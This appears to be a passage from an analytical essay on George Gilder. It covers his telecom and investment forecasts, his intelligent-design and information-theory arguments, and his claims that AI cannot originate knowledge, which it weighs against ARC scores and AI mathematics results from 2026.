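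In The Wall Street Journal's *Tumbling Into the Telechasm* (2001), Gilder blamed the crash on a rising dollar and federal regulation. He argued that the rising dollar made companies repay their loans in money worth more than what they had borrowed. Federal rules also capped what phone companies could charge for their lines and made them share new equipment with rivals, which he said left nobody willing to build fast connections to homes. Without those connections, long-distance fiber sat empty, which Gilder compared to a socialist famine with full warehouses. The next day, a columnist agreed in Capitalism Magazine's *George Gilder Shouldn’t Blame His Bungle on the Government* (2001) that federal policy had been terrible, but objected to Gilder blaming it for his own mistake.

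The point about homes has some merit, since most Americans online still used slow dial-up modems. But universities already had fast connections, and their traffic was only about doubling each year. Coffman and Odlyzko found that when Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third. The monetary argument is weaker, because American consumer prices rose by about 3 percent in both 2000 and 2001, so there was no general deflation. The price falling fastest for a fiber company was the price of bandwidth, and Gilder had predicted that it would fall.

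He and a colleague, Bret Swanson, made the case again in *Unleash Broadband* (The Wall Street Journal, 2002), where they admitted that his favored companies were down by 90 to 99 percent. They blamed regulators for the coming bankruptcy of WorldCom, the long-distance carrier, and did not discuss the $3.8 billion accounting fraud the company had disclosed two weeks earlier.

Even under ideal policy, abundance might have ruined the companies that supplied it. In *Beyond the Telechasm*, Gilder wrote that long-distance bandwidth had become 500 times cheaper since 1996 while traffic had grown 3,000-fold. Since revenue is price times quantity, it would have risen sixfold. But he also wrote that traffic was doubling every year, its "usual pace," which over five years makes only a 32-fold increase. The 3,000-fold figure roughly fits the growth since the end of 1994, before the two exceptional years.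 If the price fell 500-fold and traffic grew 32-fold, revenue would have fallen by 94 percent. This estimate is crude, because carriers also sell capacity that their customers never fill, but it shows how Gilder could be right about the price of bandwidth and wrong about the companies selling it.

By his own method, Gilder should have been wary of most of the nine stars. If the winners are the people who waste what is abundant, an investor in 2000 needed to find companies that would use cheap bandwidth, and most of the nine sold bandwidth or made equipment for it. In the 2002 op-ed, he and Swanson cited Netflix, which then mailed DVDs to its customers and had gone public less than two months before, as evidence that people wanted broadband. Techdirt's *The Rise And Fall Of George Gilder* (2002) argued more generally that many of his ideas might prove correct, if late, but that picking the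 companies to carry them out was a different matter.

In *Wealth and Poverty*, Gilder had described investment as a gift with no predetermined return. The telecom investors in effect made such a gift, though unintentionally, when they paid for fiber that later users got cheaply.

### Scoring the forecasts

The 1992 speech is a good test because Gilder set a ten-year limit on most of its forecasts. The table adds a 1994 forecast from the Elon University database and one from the 1999 lecture. The 1994 forecast was about asynchronous transfer mode, or ATM, a way of cutting all data into packets of the same size, which Gilder compared to the shipping container.

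| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1992: a billion transistors on one chip within ten years | Memory chips got there about on time, processors in 2006 | Right for memory |
| 1992: a pocket cellular phone becomes the most common personal computer | Smartphones began to outsell PCs around 2011 | Late by about ten years |
| 1992: computers "blow away the broadcast establishment" within ten years | Streaming passed broadcast and cable combined in American viewing in May 2025 | Late by more than 20 years |
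| 1994: ATM revolutionizes communications | Carriers used it for some years, then Ethernet and internet protocols displaced it | Wrong |
| 1999: Microsoft has peaked and begins a long decline | Its annual revenue rose from about $20 billion to over $280 billion by 2025 | Wrong |

Gilder described the future phone in impressive detail, saying it would recognize speech, collect mail and help its owner navigate streets. But an investor who acted on this forecast in 1992 would have waited 15 years for the iPhone, and would more likely have bought shares in Motorola than in Apple.

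Gilder's forecasts were best when he extended a trend in physics or manufacturing, though even then he exaggerated. He told the actuaries that the microchip's power would increase about a millionfold in ten years. But going from 20 million transistors, his figure for 1992, to a billion is a 50-fold increase, which becomes 2,500-fold when squared under his own law. His forecasts were worst when he had to choose between rival standards or companies. He had told Bethell that "the best technologies really do win." Kling (2000), in *Techno-Mysticism*, criticized this attitude as a belief that the spread of information technology is both inevitable and uplifting.

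Gilder's later marketing presents his record more favorably. It cites his forecasts of smartphones in 1990, streaming video in 1994 and e-commerce in 1996, according to *The Trillion Dollar Triangle Portfolio*, a 2026 Newswire release about his current stock recommendations.

### Wafers instead of chips

Gilder's investment recommendations now concern a new technology, processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. In *The Microchip Era Is About to End* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal on November 3, 2025, he wrote that these processors would replace chips and shrink data centers to "the size of a box." He wrote to investors about the same subject that day in a letter titled *Convergence X And The Wafer-Scale Breakthrough* (2025).

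A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 12 inches across, on which a factory prints many chips before cutting them apart. The printing machine can expose an area of only about 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, which limits the size of a chip. A large AI system therefore needs thousands of chips, and the links between them are slower and use more power than the wiring inside each one. Cerebras, a California company, prints connections between neighboring areas and leaves the wafer in one piece. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, has about 4 trillion transistors, with memory beside the processors. The design appeals to Gilder because it fits his law of the microcosm, which had always favored putting everything on a single piece of silicon.

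The computer designer Gene Amdahl tried to build a wafer-scale processor in the early 1980s and gave up. Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and learning, pointed out in a comment on the op-ed that wafers were already here and had been in development for some time. Tesla discontinued a related project called Dojo, as TechSpot noted. At a conference on November 19, Gilder said that wafer-scale processors would eventually affect the world economy as much as the smartphone had, according to Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute site. He conceded that the industry was reluctant to abandon a profitable global supply chain, but thought the change was only a matter of time.

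Wafer-scale computing did gain ground in 2026. In January OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras over three years, reportedly for more than $10 billion, because models running on the wafers respond to users very quickly. But 750 megawatts is enough power for several large data centers, far more than a single box. So many machines are needed partly because each wafer has limited memory. A WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about 45 of them. In the op-ed, Gilder also looked forward to production without China "or even Taiwan," using a new printing method that its developer had demonstrated on 8-inch wafers. Cerebras still gets its wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. In late 2026 conventional chips still did most of the world's AI computing.

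## The Discovery Institute, information theory and the road to his writing on AI

Gilder founded the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank, with Bruce Chapman, his friend from Harvard. It opened in 1990 as a branch of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Indianapolis, and became independent in 1991. Chapman, a former Seattle city councilman, ran it. Gilder directed its program on high technology and public policy, and argued there for deregulating telecommunications. The institute also holds the annual conference where Gilder promoted wafer-scale processors in November 2025.

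In 1996 the institute added a challenge to evolution to its work on transportation, technology and education. Chapman told The Seattle Times that he made the change out of concern for academic freedom (*Seattle's Discovery Institute scrambling to rebound after intelligent-design ruling*). Two private foundations gave nearly a million dollars that year for a new Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Anti-evolutionists Form, Fund Think Tank* (1997). Its fellows promote intelligent design, the claim that living things show evidence of a designing mind. Scientists reject the claim because natural selection already explains how complex organs develop, and because a designer with unknown powers and aims could have produced any result, so no observation could count against the idea.

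Intelligent design was tested in court after the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, introduced it into biology classes and parents sued. In December 2005, after a six-week trial, Judge John E. Jones III ruled that intelligent design was "a religious view, a mere relabeling of creationism." The institute had advised the board against teaching it and wanted schools to "teach the controversy" about evolution instead. Chapman asked the institute's fellows not to testify. Two did anyway, and one, the biochemist Michael Behe, told the court that he believed the designer was God.

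A few months earlier, Gilder had told The Boston Globe that the institute wanted schools to criticize Darwinism, not to teach an alternative, because intelligent design "itself does not have any content." A critic used the remark as the headline of The Panda's Thumb's *Gilder* (2005) and complained that the Globe's reporter had not challenged Gilder's claim that evolution cannot explain genetic information.

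### Shannon information

Gilder's own objection to Darwin came from information theory, which he had studied for his books on telecommunications. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, founded the field in 1948 to work out how much a communication line could carry. He measured the information in a message by how unexpected the message is. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is zero for an outcome that is certain and rises as the outcome becomes less likely.

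A fair coin carries 1 bit per toss. If a bent coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, heads carries only 0.15 bits, because it is the likely result, and tails carries 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. Shannon called this average the entropy of the source. A good code could compress the record of 1,000 tosses of the bent coin into about 470 binary digits, while the record of a fair coin needs all 1,000.

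Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. Random typing on 26 letters and a space bar carries 4.75 bits per character. Ordinary English carries roughly 1, because a reader can guess most of what comes next. By this measure, a page of gibberish contains more than four times as much information as a page of Shakespeare. A blog post about Gilder's economics, *Knowledge and Power* (2013), explains that a message that is as unpredictable as possible looks exactly like noise to anyone without the key to the code.

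### The essays against Darwin

Gilder (2006), in *Evolution and Me*, an essay for National Review, traced his doubts to *Sexual Suicide*. He had hoped to use evolution against feminists, but found that they could tell equally good stories about apes, so he left Darwin out of the book. (In his 1974 television interview he still attributed the difference between the sexes to evolution.)

Gilder's main argument compared DNA to a microchip. A chemist could analyze every layer of a chip without learning what program it was running, since the same chip can run many programs. Similarly, the chemistry of DNA's frame does not determine the order of the bases attached to it. Gilder also drew on what Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, called the central dogma of molecular biology, that the sequence of DNA determines the sequence of a protein and never the reverse. He concluded that information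 comes before the matter that carries it, and that "wherever there is information, there is a preceding intelligence."

Biologists would agree with much of this, but not with the conclusion. If chemistry doesn't determine the order of the bases, something else must, but it need not be a mind. Natural selection makes a sequence more common when organisms that carry it leave more offspring than those that don't. No protein rewrites DNA in this process, so it is consistent with Crick's rule.

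*Evolution of biological information* (Schneider, 2000) had already shown this happening in a computer program. Each simulated organism had a string of 256 bases containing 16 sites that a protein had to recognize. The strings started as random sequences. In every generation, the organisms that made the most mistakes died, and the rest copied themselves with occasional random errors. After several hundred generations, the sites carried about 4 bits each, the amount needed to pick out 16 places among 256.

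Gilder argued that simulations of this kind prove the need for intelligence and goals that their programmers set out to refute, because people write the "fitness functions" that decide which simulated organisms survive. Schneider did choose the rule, but he did not choose the sequences that evolved under it. In nature, organisms that fail to feed themselves die without anyone having to write a rule.

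A critic at Freethought Blogs (2007), replying to another of Gilder's essays, noted that Gilder praised intelligent design for asking the right questions without naming any. From the right, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Derbyshire Debunks Gilder* questioned why conservatives who accept spontaneous order in markets insist on a designer in nature. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had taught them that prices coordinate millions of people without anyone in charge.

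This objection doesn't apply to Gilder, because he doesn't accept spontaneous order in markets either. When Gilder was 68, Leibowitz interviewed him for The Jerusalem Post in *One on one faith in hierarchy* and asked what connected his work on sex, economics, microchips and biology. Gilder answered that the universe is hierarchical, "with creation at the top." In economics, this meant that supply creates demand.

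### *Knowledge and Power*

Gilder worked out the economics in *Knowledge and Power* (2013), partly to answer Irving Kristol, the neoconservative editor. Kristol had praised *Wealth and Poverty* but doubted that anyone could add altruism to classical economics. In the Washington Examiner's *Surprise and Creativity*, Gilder admitted that he had failed to meet this challenge and had never reconciled the man who responds to incentives with the visionary who creates new things.

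His solution was to give incentives a smaller role and treat the economy chiefly as an information system. In this view, the interest rate represents the return that everyone expects. A profit above it, or a loss, is a surprise, so people learn something from it about which ideas work. Gilder borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's remark that creativity "always comes as a surprise to us." If it did not, government planners could order the inventions they wanted. In a favorable review of *Knowledge and Power*, the Acton Institute's reviewer wrote that the surprises come from people and not from systems.

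Gilder also thought surprises need a predictable carrier. A listener can pick out a voice on a telephone line only if the line is steady, and he believed property rights, stable money, moderate taxes and family life gave enterprise the same steadiness. When a government keeps changing the rules, investors can't tell whether a company did well because of its product or the rules. According to the Hoover Institution, which interviewed him about the book, he held that these conditions develop through sacrifice and a religious order, not by themselves.

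The theory is most useful for analyzing bailouts. If a government guarantees a bank, the bank's survival doesn't show whether its loans were sound, and Gilder concluded that such guarantees destroy knowledge. An economist could reach the same conclusion without Shannon's mathematics, which creates problems for the theory in other cases. Suppose nine out of ten new restaurants fail. By Shannon's measure, a failure carries 0.15 bits of information and a success 3.32. In a trade where nine out of ten businesses succeed, the figures are reversed, and a bankruptcy carries more information than a success. Gilder accepts that people learn from losses as well as profits, but then the amount of surprise cannot measure wealth, which depends on whether anyone wants the result. Shannon's formula also requires a list of possible messages and their probabilities before anyone sends one, and a truly new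 product would not be on that list.

Shannon gave Gilder a good metaphor rather than a measurement. In *‘Knowledge and Power’ fails to convince*, a student reviewer for The Hillsdale Collegian credited Gilder with originality but suspected an "Information-Age disguise for the old" case for free markets. The book is about surprise, so it is awkward that, as the reviewer noticed, its chapter about Mitt Romney assumed he would win the 2012 election.

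### From Kurzweil to *Gaming AI*

Gilder's interest in AI is older than this theory. In 1998 he gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil a session at his Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe. Kurzweil was about to publish *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that within about thirty years people would scan their brains into computers and live on as programs. In *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Dembski (2021), a mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design, recalled moderating the discussion. The philosopher John Searle was among Kurzweil's critics. Searle's best-known argument imagines a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Searle thought that a computer also follows rules without understanding.

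Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in the hotel bar at that conference. Joy later traced to that meeting the unease that led him to write "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," a widely read article in Wired in 2000, which warned that intelligent machines and other new technologies might end the human race. Gilder did not share this fear. Jay Richards, his colleague at the institute, edited the debate into *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), which includes replies by Kurzweil.

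In *Life After Google* (2018), Gilder predicted that Google's business approach, which combined AI and huge stores of data with free services for users, would fail to scale and would collapse. He expected companies built on blockchains, ledgers that many independent computers maintain together, to replace it. In *Creationism on the Blockchain*, Gerard granted that Gilder "knows his stuff about technology" but called his case for blockchain rambling and unconvincing. The forecast has failed so far. The annual revenue of Google's parent company rose from $137 billion in 2018 to about $400 billion in 2025, and Google remains one of the leading developers of AI.

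In *Gaming AI* (2020), a short book that the institute gave away, Gilder argued on philosophical grounds that machines cannot originate knowledge and that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human beings in nearly all intellectual work, is impossible. The book relies on Charles Sanders Peirce, a nineteenth-century American philosopher who held that a sign refers to an object only through an interpretation. Gilder argued that a computer turns symbols into other symbols by rules, but nothing in the symbols connects them to the world. A person therefore has to supply what they stand for, as the reader of a map does, and also has to supply the computer's goal.

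He explained AI's victories at chess and Go the same way. In a game, as Mind Matters (2020) summarized the point, the map is the territory, because the position on the board is all there is to know. Outside games, he thought AI researchers wrongly assumed "reliable links" between symbols and their objects (Mind Matters, *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn't Follow Our Rules*, 2020). In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?*, he called the expectation that machines will outgrow human minds "delusional" and said AI "can do jobs that human beings define." He did see a danger that people would "worship it and defer to it," according to Mind Matters.

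In *Life after Capitalism* (2023), he returned to economics and defined wealth as knowledge and growth as learning. He has also continued the old debate at COSM, the institute's technology conference, where Kurzweil spoke in 2019. COSM's *2025 Speakers* (2025) lists a dinner panel on whether human beings are machines, and Gilder wrote in his invitation that "the vibes are shifting toward mind."

### Gödel, Turing and the oracle

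Gilder thinks mathematics has already shown that computers "could not transcend their creators," as he wrote in an essay for Financial Sense. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Gilder reads this to mean that every such system depends on a mind outside it.

The standard reply, which Alan Turing gave in 1950, is that nobody has shown that people escape the same limit. A mathematician has to know that a system is consistent to see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. For a complicated system she usually can't know that, and if she assumes it, a machine can make the same assumption and draw the same conclusion. Nobody has proved that human reasoning is consistent, either.

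Gilder also identifies the human programmer with Turing's "oracle," which Turing said could not be a machine. But the oracle in Turing's 1939 paper was an imaginary device that instantly answers questions no computer or programmer can settle in general, such as whether any given program will ever stop.

Gilder told Mind Matters that a map of one brain's connections would take about a zettabyte of data, as much as a map of the whole internet, although the brain runs on 12 to 14 watts. The zettabyte is roughly the size of the microscope images needed to make such a map, so it does not measure how much a brain knows. Networks do use far more power than a brain, which makes machine intelligence expensive, but this does not show that it is impossible.

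### Whether machines can originate knowledge

The argument about surprise is no stronger. Gilder holds that a machine following rules produces nothing unexpected, according to the summary in Investing by the Books' review *Gilder, George*. But random numbers can easily supply surprise, and language models use them when they pick their next word. Every mathematical proof also follows by rules from its axioms, so if following rules prevented a computer's proof from containing anything new, the same would be true of a mathematician's.

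Gilder's remaining claim, about meaning, may be right. A reviewer for the Independent Institute illustrated it with a program that sorts pictures, which receives only pixels and needs people to link its labels to objects. Many philosophers reply that cameras and feedback can supply that link. No test has settled whether a computer understands anything, but researchers can test whether a system finds things nobody knew, which it could do without understanding.

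Gilder has underestimated computers before. In 2006 he wrote that no computer could model the folding of proteins, even in principle. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating each step, so it doesn't disprove his claim if "model" means only simulating the folding process. The publisher's description of his book *Gaming AI* on Apple Books counts protein folding among the tasks at which AI has triumphed.

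Gilder (2026) repeated a more recent piece of evidence in *Freedom and the Future*, his Claremont Review of Books review of *How Progress Ends* by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Frey had cited ARC, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids that change according to a hidden rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Gilder reported that language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed near zero, with a version of GPT-4 scoring about 5 percent. He added that new skills require creativity, which appears in "surprising anomalies" rather than in averages.

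The scores were out of date by the time the review appeared. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC within the test's cost limit and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, though he did not consider it a general intelligence. He and his colleagues released a harder version of the test in 2025, and models at first scored in the single digits on it. A Google model reached 84.6 percent on that version in February 2026.

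The mathematics problems of autumn 2026 are a harder test, because nobody already had the answers. The most famous result is a poor example because the origin of its method is disputed. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work ("Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026).

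Other cases are clearer. In "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding," OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which computer scientists had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) reported their statement that the method's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI." Their own work was to check, simplify and clarify it.

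Gilder could reply that people chose these problems and built the software that checks the proofs. He made that argument about simulated evolution in 2006, and his 2020 remark about jobs that human beings define suggests the same view. That is true, but it gives those people too much credit. A proof checker can reject bad steps but does not suggest good ones. Henri Poincaré posed his conjecture about the shape of three-dimensional spaces in 1904, but the proof is credited to Grigori Perelman, who found it about a century later.

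Gilder would do better to say that people still decide which questions are worth answering. He could then cite "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), in which 25 Fields Medal winners, led by Terence Tao, argued that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding. But they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, while Gilder's argument implies that it cannot.
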